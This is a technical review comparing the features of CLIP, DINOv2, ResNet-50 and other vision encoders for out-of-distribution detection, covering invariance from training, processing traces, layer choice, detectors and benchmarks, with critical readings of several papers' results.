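*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a colour histogram, which records how often each colour occurs in an image, to a network's features. The classifier ignored the histogram, so its predictions stayed the same. But on CIFAR-10, the distance between the features of an image and those of a copy with altered colours rose by 0.135, while the distance barely changed for flipped or cropped copies. Two classifiers can therefore make the same predictions from features that differ in their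 sensitivity to colour. Knowing that ResNet-50 learned from class labels isn't enough to predict what else its features contain.

CLIP's training rewards features that describe what captions mention, and captions rarely mention the exact layout of a scene. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate the information in an image and so limit what the encoder retains. Zhao and colleagues likewise see no training signal that would make CLIP keep fine detail.

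Oquab and colleagues compared their largest DINOv2 model with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. On a hard test of finding other photographs of the same Oxford landmark, DINOv2 had a mean average precision of 52.3% and OpenCLIP had 19.7%. When they trained a single linear layer to predict how far each point in a room was from the camera, the error was 0.344 with DINOv2 features and 0.541 with OpenCLIP features.

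But features learned from captions can also keep fine distinctions, not only the general subject of an image. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP and DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, on the same 10 million images with the same architecture. Linear classifiers on the two sets of features were about equally accurate on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO). With CLIP features, they were much more accurate on car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and more accurate on bird species (52.3% against 43.0%), though slightly less accurate on flowers. Web captions presumably often name a car's model or a bird's species.

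Self-distillation, unlike the other two tasks, directly penalises some differences. Besides different crops, the student and teacher networks receive random changes such as colour shifts, conversion to grey and blur, and their outputs still have to match. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) gives a short proof of what this does. Let q and p be the outputs for two altered versions of an image. The loss is

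−Σ q log p = H(q) + Σ q log(q/p),

where H(q) is the entropy of q and doesn't depend on p. The last term is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so the loss for a given q is lowest when both versions produce the same output. With q = (0.9, 0.1), for example, the loss is 0.33 if p is the same and 0.55 if p is (0.6, 0.4). A network that minimises the loss therefore gives the same output whichever of the training alterations an image has undergone.

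This is harmful when the alterations affect needed information. *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (2026) gives orientation, colour, texture and fine structure as examples of properties that can distinguish classes but that this kind of training can suppress.

The proof leaves open whether a detector can recover the suppressed information. The loss applies to the output of the head, a small network on top of the features, whereas a detector uses the features themselves. The head can discard information about blur that the features still contain, just as a classifier can ignore a colour histogram.

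A network that gave every image the same output would also have a low loss, so DINOv2's training has to prevent this. One of the terms that Oquab and colleagues added to spread the features out is −(1/n) Σ log d_i, where d_i is the distance from image i's features to the nearest other features in a batch of n. It becomes large when two images have nearly the same features, so training pushes them apart. Adding it raised average precision on an easier version of the Oxford landmark test from 55.6% to 63.9%. The k-NN score also depends on distances to near neighbours, so it may benefit too, but this experiment didn't measure OOD detection.

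### Images that CLIP confuses and DINOv2 separates

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the ViT-L/14 versions of CLIP and DINOv2 to search ImageNet and a collection of web images for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP features but below 0.6 in DINOv2 features. From the results they prepared 150 pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

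The differences fell into nine groups: orientation, the presence of a particular feature, state, number, position, colour, physical structure, text and viewpoint. Tong and colleagues tested ten CLIP-type models on matching pairs of images to pairs of descriptions, using 15 pairs per group. Larger models and more training data helped only with colour and state. No model matched more than 26.7% of the orientation pairs correctly, and a model with five billion parameters matched 13.3%.

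Because DINOv2 served as the reference, this search could find only images that CLIP confuses. Liu and colleagues searched in both directions with their matched encoders and found images that CLIP confuses and images that DINO confuses. CLIP gave high similarity to pictures with the same kind of object or the same written words, even when their styles differed, while DINO did so for pictures with similar colours and styles, even when they showed different things.

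DINO's sensitivity to colour is surprising, since its training alters colours at random. These random shifts are limited in size, so they may make the network insensitive to small colour differences but not large ones. The features may also retain colour information that the projection head discards.

The evidence on orientation is mixed. Liu and colleagues found DINO less sensitive to it than CLIP, but *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) rotated images by increasing angles and found that similarity to the original fell fastest with DINOv2. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different models and mirroring an image changes it differently from rotating it.

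Highly similar CLIP features can still preserve a difference between two images. For example, two unit-length feature vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 0.32 apart. If in-distribution features vary very little in the direction of that difference, a Mahalanobis detector can measure it as a large distance.

*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) also found that CLIP's image encoder captures more information than CLIP uses to match images to text. Language models connected to a CLIP encoder answered questions about spatial relations accurately, while CLIP's own matching was close to chance. However, such language models often receive separate features for every patch of the image. The detectors described here use one list of features for the whole image, which may not contain the same information.

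### Traces of compression, cameras and blur

Some encoders' features retain information about a photograph's file quality and camera, which have little to do with its subject. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 frozen encoders. They recompressed, sharpened or resized images in several ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the features. With CLIP-type encoders, the classifier could exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet for all three kinds of processing, including compression, which had six possible settings. Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 generally gave the lowest accuracy. Encoders trained with class labels varied, and those with the newer ConvNeXt architecture kept many traces.

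These traces also affect distances. Ramos and colleagues looked up each photograph's ten nearest neighbours and counted how many came from the same kind of camera, smartphone or other. The share was 70.0% for a CLIP ViT-L/14 and 54.1% for a DINOv2 ViT-L/14. They also tested whether encoders could find a second photograph of the same scene taken with a different kind of camera. An encoder that otherwise almost always found it could succeed less than 85% of the time when the other candidates came from the same kind of camera as the query. A k-NN detector on such features may therefore respond to a new camera even if the subject is familiar.

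To test why CLIP retains more of these traces than DINOv2, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on 15 million captioned images twice, with and without the colour changes, grey conversion and blur used to train DINOv2. The alterations greatly reduced the traces of compression, sharpening and resizing, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on traces of the camera. Since the captions and architecture stayed the same, this is good evidence that the alterations account for much of the difference between CLIP and DINOv2. They don't explain all of it, because SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different loss, retains fewer compression traces than CLIP despite being trained without such alterations.

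Patch features can behave differently from whole-image features. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) reconstructed images from the patch features of pictures blurred to different degrees. Less blur made the reconstructions from DINOv2 features much more realistic but hardly changed those from CLIP features. DINOv2's patch features therefore contained information about sharpness that CLIP's lacked. This may be because DINOv2 is also trained to predict the content of masked patches, which requires local detail.

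### What earlier layers retain

A network's earlier layers can contain information that later layers drop. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) matched concept words to each of the 12 layers of a CLIP ViT-B/16. Words for colours and textures were most common in layers 2 to 5, and words for objects and activities in layers 9 to 12. The pattern was similar on all eight datasets they examined.

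The OOD detection method that uses these layers starts from a familiarity score. To get this score, it compares an image's features with the text features of each ID class name, converts the similarities to probabilities with a softmax, and takes the highest probability. The method computes this score at every layer by passing the layer's features through CLIP's final projection, then averages the scores from up to five layers, always including the last.

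They chose the layers without OOD images. For each combination of layers, they scored unlabelled ID images, sorted the scores into a histogram and measured its entropy, −Σ p_b log p_b, where p_b is the share of images in bin b. They picked the combination with the lowest entropy, meaning the most concentrated ID scores. With ImageNet as the ID set, the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets changed as follows.

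| CLIP encoder | Last layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.3% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 45.2% | 41.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 37.2% | 37.1% |

Combining layers helped the two smaller ViTs most and the ViT-L/14 hardly at all. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute this partly to greater overlap between the layers of the larger model. For the ViT-B/16, FPR95 on Textures fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, which is consistent with early layers adding information about texture. But it rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a set of scene photographs. On the near-OOD set NINCO, it fell from 79.7% to 66.7%.

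A single early layer usually did worse than the last one. Early layers may still contain useful information that CLIP's projection misses, because the projection was trained only on the last layer's output. A k-NN score computed directly from each layer's features would compare the layers more fairly, without needing class names.

Also, no fixed set of layers works best for every dataset. Only four combinations were among the 50 best for both ImageNet and Pascal VOC, a smaller set of everyday objects. The gains were less reliable for DINOv2 than for CLIP. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that the benefit may depend on whether the shift is semantic or covariate. The OOD sets in *Mysteries of the Deep* all show new content, so they don't test whether early layers would help DINOv2 detect blur or noise.

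### Three encoders on the same task

Bhuyan compares CLIP (ViT-B/32), DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) and ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. Bhuyan enlarges the images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels and fits two diffusion models for each encoder, one to the raw features and one to features standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the ID training set. The familiarity score is the log-likelihood under the fitted model.

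Bhuyan also proposes two diagnostics that use only ID images and are meant to predict what each model will detect. One is the share of the variance in log-likelihood that an image's class explains:

η² = SS_between / SS_total.

SS_total adds up the squared differences between each image's log-likelihood and the overall mean. SS_between does the same after replacing each log-likelihood with the average for its class. Suppose two cats have log-likelihoods of 10 and 12, and two trucks have 14 and 16. The overall mean is 13, so SS_total is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The class averages are 11 and 15, each 2 away from the overall mean, so SS_between is 4 × 2² = 16 and η² is 16/20 = 0.8. Bhuyan takes a high η² as a sign that the model reflects fine class differences and will detect new classes well. Computing η² requires class labels, although the detector itself does not.

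The other diagnostic measures how much the average log-likelihood drops when Bhuyan blurs the ID test images slightly and adds noise:

Δμ = μ_clean − μ_corrupt.

A model with a large drop should detect covariate shift. The table shows the diagnostics and the AUROC on three OOD sets: house numbers (SVHN), new object classes (CIFAR-100) and corrupted CIFAR-10 images (CIFAR-10C).

| Encoder and features | η² | Δμ | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
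|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, standardised | 0.096 | 282 | **0.977** | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| CLIP, raw | 0.133 | 180 | 0.975 | 0.830 | 0.887 |
| DINOv2, standardised | 0.243 | 81 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| DINOv2, raw | 0.154 | 93 | 0.868 | **0.964** | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50, standardised | 0.109 | 4,171 | 0.762 | 0.770 | **0.981** |
| ResNet-50, raw | 0.071 | 691 | 0.737 | 0.697 | 0.926 |

Each encoder is best on one OOD set. Bhuyan concludes that the encoders are strictly specialised, with CLIP best for a change of domain such as house numbers, DINOv2 for new classes and ResNet-50 for corruption, and gives this as the reason for combining them. All three score at least 0.999 on Textures and CelebA faces.

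DINOv2 detects corrupted pictures at close to chance level, which is consistent with its training on altered crops. The paper's introduction also calls CLIP "nearly blind" to corruption, but CLIP's AUROC of 0.907 contradicts that.

### How well the diagnostics predict detection

Bhuyan ranks the six models by each diagnostic and compares that ranking with their ranking by AUROC. The rank correlation with AUROC is 0.771 for η² on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 for Δμ on CIFAR-10C.

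With six models, a correlation of 0.771 is weak evidence. Six items can be ordered in 720 ways, and 37 of these give a correlation at least that high. A random order therefore has a 5.1% chance of doing so, or about 10% if equally strong negative correlations also count. Both figures are above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because the six models come from only three encoders. The log-likelihoods from the raw and standardised versions of an encoder have a rank correlation of about 0.92 on ID images, so they aren't independent tests. If each encoder counts once, a random order would match perfectly one time in six. The correlation of 1.0 for Δμ is also less surprising than it looks, since Δμ comes from blurred and noisy CIFAR-10 images, and CIFAR-10C contains the same kinds of images.

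η² has a further problem. It measures whether classes differ in their average likelihood, not whether their features are separate. If ten classes formed ten distinct clusters of equal density, η² would be close to zero. Standardising DINOv2's features raises η² from 0.154 to 0.243 but leaves the AUROC on CIFAR-100 unchanged. Bhuyan also expects a low η² to indicate good detection of house numbers, yet the model with the lowest η², ResNet-50 with raw features, is the worst at it.

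Δμ depends on the scale of the log-likelihoods, which tends to grow with the number of features. ResNet-50 has four times as many features as CLIP, which may explain part of its larger drop. Dividing Δμ by the standard deviation of the clean images' log-likelihoods would make encoders easier to compare.

The diagnostics also suggest that corruption changes DINOv2's features. When Bhuyan recomputes η² on corrupted ID images, it falls from 0.243 to 0.112 for DINOv2's standardised features, while CLIP's η² barely changes (0.096 to 0.092). Bhuyan attributes the fall to DINOv2's invariance to corruption, but if the features were invariant, neither their likelihoods nor η² would change.

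### How much depends on the detector

No detector can find a difference that the encoder has discarded, so if one detector misses a difference and another finds it in the same features, the encoder kept it and the first detector failed to detect it. We can check for this in Bhuyan's paper, which also reports the k-NN score, with k = 50, for all three encoders. The table compares it with the diffusion model that Bhuyan selects for each encoder in the main results.

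| Encoder | Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Diffusion model | **0.977** | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| CLIP | k-NN | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | Diffusion model | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| DINOv2 | k-NN | **0.978** | **0.976** | 0.867 |
| ResNet-50 | Diffusion model | 0.762 | 0.770 | **0.981** |
| ResNet-50 | k-NN | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 |

Replacing the diffusion model with k-NN raises DINOv2's AUROC on corrupted pictures from 0.569 to 0.867, so its features do contain information about corruption that the diffusion model largely misses. ResNet-50 improves from 0.762 to 0.970 on house numbers, so its apparent weakness there also comes mainly from the detector. CLIP drops from first place to last on the same images.

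The same thing happens on house numbers when CIFAR-100 is the ID set. Switching from the diffusion model on standardised features to k-NN raises DINOv2's AUROC from 0.642 to 0.881 and ResNet-50's from 0.519 to 0.770, while CLIP's falls from 0.903 to 0.734. So whether CLIP seems to specialise in changes of domain depends on the detector.

The other two specialisations appear with both detectors: DINOv2 is best at finding new classes and ResNet-50 is best at finding corruption. ResNet-50 stays weak on new classes (0.770 and 0.775), which suggests that its features lack some of the information needed to detect them. DINOv2 remains the worst on corruption, and its k-NN detector still has an FPR95 of 74.6%. But its gap to ResNet-50 shrinks from 0.41 to 0.07, so "strict specialisation" is too strong a term.

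Bhuyan doesn't investigate why the diffusion model misses corruption in DINOv2's features. The cause may be the same problem that makes flows assign high likelihood to single-colour images. If corruption makes features less distinctive, it could move them towards the centre of the ID features, where the fitted density is high but few training images lie. The k-NN score would flag these images because their nearest neighbours are far away. Checking whether corrupted images have features closer to the ID mean would test this.

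### What else differs between the encoders

Even where both detectors give the same ranking, the training task may not be the cause. The encoders also differ in other ways, as the specifications listed by Ramos and colleagues and by Bhuyan show.

| | CLIP | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 400 million | 142 million | 1.28 million |
| Architecture | ViT, 32-pixel patches | ViT, 14-pixel patches | Convolutional |
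| Parameters | 86 million | 86 million | 26 million |
| Number of features | 512 | 768 | 2,048 |
| Parameters of each diffusion model | 7.5 million | 16.7 million | 118 million |

Patch size matters because the test pictures are small. After enlargement, each CLIP patch covers between four and five original pixels in each direction, while each DINOv2 patch covers two. DINOv2 may be better at separating similar objects partly because it divides the pictures more finely.

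Size is hard to compare too. DINOv2's ViT-B/14 has about as many parameters as CLIP's ViT-B/32, but it learned from a much larger model. The detectors also differ in size because Bhuyan uses a larger diffusion model when there are more features. The diffusion model for ResNet-50 features has almost 16 times as many parameters as the one for CLIP features.

Liu and colleagues removed most of these differences for CLIP and DINO by using the same images and architecture, but they didn't test OOD detection. ResNet-50 would allow a similar comparison of all three kinds of training, since versions trained with class labels, captions and self-distillation already exist.

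## Which encoder best detects unfamiliar kinds of object?

For ordinary photographs, the evidence is strongest for DINOv2 when a detector can use only images. CLIP becomes competitive when the names of the known classes are available, because its text encoder allows the detector to compare an image with those names. New classes that closely resemble known ones remain hard to detect with either encoder.

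### Six encoders on ImageNet

Zhao and colleagues compared six frozen encoders of the same size and type (ViT-B): DINO, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They used ImageNet-1K as the ID set and took OOD images from iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene-photograph datasets SUN and Places. They used the k-NN score for DINO, DINOv2 and MAE. For the three CLIP-type encoders, they tried four detectors and reported the best result, which gave these encoders an advantage.

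DINOv2 still did much better than SigLIP, with an average FPR95 of 29.3% against 54.2%. It accepted only 3.0% of the iNaturalist images, but 35.3% of Textures, 36.0% of SUN and 42.8% of Places. A network trained on ImageNet's class labels also did better than SigLIP, averaging 38.0% with k-NN. The main results table gives 28.3% for DINOv2 with k-NN, but the supplement shows that this figure is for a fine-tuned version.

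The size of DINOv2's lead depends on the detector. The supplement also reports three scores computed from the outputs of an ImageNet classifier, and DINOv2 is ahead of CLIP with all three. Its lead in average FPR95 is 19.0 percentage points with the highest softmax probability (40.9% against 59.9%), but 4.6 points with the energy score, ln Σ exp(l_k) (52.0% against 56.6%). The energy score also supplies the class information in ViM.

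Zhao and colleagues attribute DINOv2's lead to its training, especially the masked-patch task, which encourages the model to learn fine detail. In their view, CLIP's training lacks this emphasis. When they plotted the features of 11 ImageNet classes from three broader groups, the classes formed clearer clusters with DINOv2 than with CLIP.

Missing detail can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP's features separated car models and bird species better than DINO's when Liu and colleagues trained both on the same images. DINOv2 may also benefit from its training images, which Oquab and colleagues chose partly for their resemblance to ImageNet.

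In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced ImageNet with OpenImages, another large collection of labelled photographs. They picked 1,000 classes at random as ID and another 1,000 as OOD. They also made a harder OOD set from classes that share broader groups with the ID classes in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. On the random classes, DINOv2 with k-NN had an FPR95 of 8.2%, and the best CLIP-based method had 9.9%. On the related classes, the figures were 17.2% and 29.9%. This supports the claim that DINOv2 is mainly better at telling similar classes apart.

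### How much the training method matters

Ding and colleagues tested three encoders trained without labels or captions, again with ImageNet-1K as the ID set. The table shows each encoder's AUROC with k-NN, along with results from the same study for a ViT trained on class labels.

| Encoder | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Textures | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.480 | 0.605 | 0.890 | 0.686 | 0.666 |
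| DINO | 0.883 | 0.853 | **0.942** | 0.816 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | **0.991** | **0.951** | 0.917 | 0.867 | **0.931** |
| ViT with labels | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.930 | **0.889** | 0.925 |

MAE and DINO both use the ViT-B/16 architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet images, so the large gap between their results must come from the training method. MAE's features work well on Textures but are slightly worse than chance on iNaturalist, where the detector has to recognise unfamiliar species. This may be because MAE is trained to fill in missing pixels, which depends more on colour and texture than on the kind of object shown.

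The comparison of DINO with DINOv2 is less controlled, because DINOv2's training set also has about a hundred times as many images. DINOv2 is better on three of the four OOD sets, but DINO is better on Textures with all three label-free detectors in the study.

Ding and colleagues found that the encoder matters more than the detector. For the three encoders trained without labels, changing the detector moves the average AUROC by at most 0.028, while replacing MAE with DINOv2 raises it by 0.265 with k-NN. But most of that difference comes from MAE's poor results. With the residual detector, DINO and DINOv2 differ by only 0.022. If MAE is excluded, the choice of detector can matter about as much as the choice between DINO and DINOv2.

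DINOv2 also has no clear lead over the ViT trained with labels. The two are almost level with k-NN, and the ViT is ahead with the diffusion model (0.952 against 0.932). The ViT may have an unfair advantage on ImageNet-O, though. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues note in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) that the ImageNet-O images come from ImageNet-21K, which this ViT was trained on. It may have seen labels for the classes that the detector is supposed to flag as unfamiliar.

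ResNet50d's average with k-NN (0.897) falls between those of DINO and DINOv2, although it learned from labels and has a different architecture.

### Conflicting results on ImageNet-O

Zhao and colleagues also tested DINOv2 on two near-OOD sets, ImageNet-O and NINCO. They report an average FPR95 of 8.9% with k-NN, compared with 77.2% for SigLIP. Ding and colleagues measured 57.6% for DINOv2 on ImageNet-O, also with k-NN.

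The two results can't come from the same experiment. An average of 8.9% would allow at most 17.8% on ImageNet-O, even if DINOv2 had made no errors on NINCO. Zhao and colleagues don't state their k, but a different k is unlikely to be the cause, because the two studies agree closely on the other OOD sets they share (3.0% and 3.5% on iNaturalist, and 35.3% in both on Textures).

The supplement doesn't resolve the conflict, because its tables cover only the four standard OOD sets and OpenImages. A simple misprint is unlikely. The paper reports that DINOv2 leads NegPrompt, a CLIP-based method that learns text prompts for what an image doesn't show, by 49.94 percentage points on these two sets. If DINOv2's true average were around 50%, NegPrompt would have to accept nearly every OOD image as in-distribution.

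The figure from Ding and colleagues is more credible because they list results for each OOD set separately and their other results on ImageNet-O are similar. Even their best detector for the ViT, which uses class labels, has an FPR95 of 32.8% on ImageNet-O. The 8.9% is not reliable evidence of how well DINOv2 detects similar classes.

DINOv2 probably still beats CLIP on ImageNet-O, but by less than it beats SigLIP. Adaloglou and colleagues tested a CLIP ViT-B with a detector that uses class names, and it accepted 78.2% of ImageNet-O images as familiar. That is about 20 percentage points more than DINOv2 accepted in the study by Ding and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues report a 68-point gap between DINOv2 and SigLIP. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ.

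### Using class names with CLIP

CLIP places images and text in the same feature space, so a class name can serve as a reference point in place of ID images. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this into maximum concept matching (MCM), the class-name score that Meza De la Jara and colleagues later averaged over several layers. They put each class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog". If s_i is the cosine similarity between an image's features and the text features of class i, the score is

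S(x) = max over i of exp(s_i / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ),

where the sum runs over all classes and the temperature τ is 1 in most of their experiments.

The softmax matters because the highest similarity alone doesn't show whether one class stands out. Suppose there are three classes, and one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15 while another has 0.30, 0.28 and 0.28. Both have the same highest similarity, but their MCM scores are 0.37 and 0.34, so the first image counts as more familiar. With CLIP ViT-B/16 and ImageNet-1K as the ID set, the softmax lowered average FPR95 on the four standard OOD sets from 69.1% to 42.7%.

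MCM needs no ID images except to set the threshold, but it works less well as the number of classes grows. Average FPR95 was 0.3% with ten ImageNet classes, 32.6% with 100 and 42.7% with all 1,000. With more class names, an unfamiliar image is more likely to match one of them.

Ming and colleagues also compared MCM with the class version of the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same CLIP image encoder. MCM had an average AUROC of 0.908, and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.731. The gap suggests that text helps, but it may overstate how much, because this version of the Mahalanobis distance performs poorly on CLIP features. Adaloglou and colleagues tested several detectors on ViT-G, a CLIP encoder with 1.8 billion parameters, using ImageNet-1K as the ID set and NINCO as the OOD set.

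| Detector | Information about the ID classes | AUROC on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Class Mahalanobis | Labelled images | 0.815 |
| MCM | Class names | 0.834 |
| Nearest neighbour | Unlabelled images | 0.840 |
| Classifier trained on guessed labels | Class names and unlabelled images | 0.887 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Labelled images | **0.893** |

Class names alone do no better here than unlabelled images alone, but combining the two helps. To combine them, Adaloglou and colleagues give each unlabelled in-distribution image the class name closest to it in feature space. They train a linear classifier on the frozen features with these guessed labels, and use the classifier's energy score to detect unfamiliar objects.

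MCM's results also vary between studies. With a CLIP ViT-B, Ming and colleagues report an FPR95 of 30.9% on iNaturalist, but Adaloglou and colleagues got 52.2% when they repeated the test. Adaloglou and colleagues attribute the difference to the weights. They used the official ones from Radford and colleagues, and say that Ming and colleagues used a version trained on other web data. This makes results for "CLIP" hard to compare unless a paper specifies the weights.

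### Adding words for unfamiliar things

MCM compares an image only with the names of known classes. A later method, NegLabel, also compares it with thousands of "negative" words from WordNet that differ in meaning from those names. Let A be the sum of exp(s/κ) over the known class names, where s is the cosine similarity between the image and a name, and κ = 0.01. Let B be the same sum over a group of negative words. The score is the average of A / (A + B) over several such groups.

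Suppose a photograph of a fern has a similarity of 0.30 to "cabbage", the only known class, and 0.33 to "fern", the only negative word. Dividing by κ turns the difference of 0.03 into 3, so B is about 20 times as large as A. The score is 1/21, or about 0.05, and the detector flags the fern as unfamiliar.

The method fails if a supposedly negative word describes a known class. If "puppy" is on the list and the known classes include dog breeds, a photograph of a young dog may look unfamiliar. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, correct for such words without having to identify them. They treat the list as a mixture in which a share τ of the words relates to known classes. To imitate those words, they add a little random noise to the text features of the known class names. They then replace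 B with a quantity proportional to

(average of exp(s/κ) over the list) − τ · (average of exp(s/κ) over the imitations).

This subtracts the contribution expected from related words. Peng and colleagues use 12,000 words from WordNet and set τ to 0.5. The table compares the FPR95 they report for the three text-based methods with a CLIP ViT-B/16 to Zhao and colleagues' results for DINOv2.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
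|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, k-NN | 3.0% | 36.0% | 42.8% | **35.3%** | 29.3% |
| CLIP, MCM | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| CLIP, NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| CLIP, Peng and colleagues | **1.8%** | **16.9%** | **32.1%** | 38.7% | **22.4%** |

With negative words, CLIP goes from clearly worse than DINOv2 to better on average. Most of its advantage is on the two scene datasets, and DINOv2 is still slightly ahead on Textures.

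These gains depend on which words are in the negative list. When Peng and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, their average FPR95 rose from 22.4% to 42.8%. It rose from 1.8% to 54.9% on iNaturalist, where the test images show plants, presumably because few species names are common words, but fell slightly on Places. Choosing a negative word list therefore means guessing what unfamiliar images will show, and WordNet happens to cover the usual OOD sets well. An image that no listed word describes would be harder to detect.

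Peng and colleagues' main experiments also omit ImageNet-O and NINCO, so they don't show whether negative words fix CLIP's weakness on classes that resemble the known ones.

### ResNet and ViT versions of CLIP

CLIP's ResNet and ViT versions are trained in the same way, so they can be used to compare the two architectures. Ming and colleagues tested MCM with a large ResNet (RN50x4) and a ViT-B/16 of similar size. Average AUROC was 0.900 for the ResNet and 0.908 for the ViT. The ViT was much better on iNaturalist, with an FPR95 of 30.9% against the ResNet's 44.5%, but the ResNet was slightly better on both scene datasets.

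Peng and colleagues tested four CLIP encoders with ImageNet-1K as the ID set. The table gives average FPR95 on the same four OOD sets.

| CLIP image encoder | MCM | NegLabel | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 30.7% | 28.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 50.0% | 27.9% | 24.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | **43.9%** | 25.4% | **22.4%** |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.2% | **24.8%** | 23.2% |

The standard ResNet-50 is the worst of the four encoders with every method, but it is smaller than the ViTs. Negative words make a larger difference than the choice of encoder. ResNet-50 with negative words does much better than even ViT-L/14 with MCM. So a poor result for a ResNet isn't good evidence against convolutional networks in general, especially as the larger ResNet nearly matches a ViT.

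### Accuracy as a guide to detection

If an encoder's features separate the known classes well, they may also separate new classes from known ones. Adaloglou and colleagues tested this idea with 25 frozen encoders. They measured ID accuracy by classifying each test image from its 20 nearest training images. They detected OOD images by their similarity to the single nearest training image, which requires no labels. They repeated the comparison with ImageNet as ID and ImageNet-O or NINCO as OOD, and with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in both roles.

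Among the CLIP models, a linear fit on accuracy explained at least 92% of the variance in AUROC in all four tests. Someone with labelled ID images could therefore compare CLIP models by their accuracy, without needing OOD images.

Some agreement between the two measurements is expected because both rely on nearest neighbours in the same features. The CLIP models also range from small to very large, and larger ones tend to do better at both tasks. When Adaloglou and colleagues compared encoders of a single size, ViT-B, the best encoder on one CIFAR test was not always the best on the other.

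Accuracy is also a weaker guide when encoders differ in how they were trained. On the CIFAR tests, R² was 0.95 for CLIP models but 0.82 for encoders trained on ImageNet with or without labels. In the supplement by Zhao and colleagues, CLIP and DINOv2 have similar ImageNet accuracies, 79.4% and 81.7%. But when the highest softmax probability is the detector, 59.9% of OOD images are mistaken for in-distribution ones with CLIP, compared with 40.9% with DINOv2.

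Adaloglou and colleagues call the largest CLIP models the best label-free detectors of their time, but they didn't test DINOv2. Their CLIP ViT-G had an AUROC of 0.880 on ImageNet-O. In Ding and colleagues' study, DINOv2's ViT-B reached 0.867 with about one twentieth as many parameters.

### A benchmark for large pretrained encoders

In most of these tests, ID and OOD images come from different datasets, so a detector can succeed by using differences in how the images were collected. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi, 2024) introduces a benchmark, OODDB, that avoids this. It randomly assigns about half of a single dataset's classes to the ID set and the rest to the OOD set, and averages results over three such splits.

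The datasets cover textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and everyday objects. The everyday objects come from DomainNet, which shows the same classes in six visual styles. The researchers selected 100 DomainNet classes that overlap as little as possible with ImageNet's.

The table gives the average AUROC when all images come from the same dataset and style. The detector is k-NN with k = 1, which worked better than larger values in the researchers' preliminary tests. They scaled the features to unit length for encoders trained on class labels.

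| Encoder | Training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (ViT-L) | 142 million images, no labels | **0.798** |
| BiT | ImageNet-21K labels | 0.767 |
| DINO (ViT-B) | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 0.730 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1K labels | 0.720 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K labels | 0.707 |

DINOv2 is again the best, but it accepts 66.7% of the images of new classes at the usual threshold. The same researchers also tested DINOv2 on the standard benchmark with ImageNet-1K as ID, using the distance to the nearest class mean. They got an AUROC of 0.925 and an FPR95 of 31.6%, close to the results of Zhao and colleagues. The lower scores on OODDB are therefore due to harder tests rather than a poor implementation.

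Training without labels does not by itself explain DINOv2's success. SimCLR, an older method that also trains without labels, learns to match altered copies of an image, and its AUROC was only 0.533. Like MAE's results, this suggests that the particular training method matters more than whether it uses labels.

Class names helped less than on the ImageNet tests. MCM worked well for the everyday objects in DomainNet but poorly for textures, aerial photographs and car models. Using CLIP's image features instead gave much better results on average. Ming and colleagues had found an average FPR95 of 0.08% for MCM with car models as the ID classes, but their OOD images showed plants, scenes and textures, which are far easier to tell from cars than one car model is from another.

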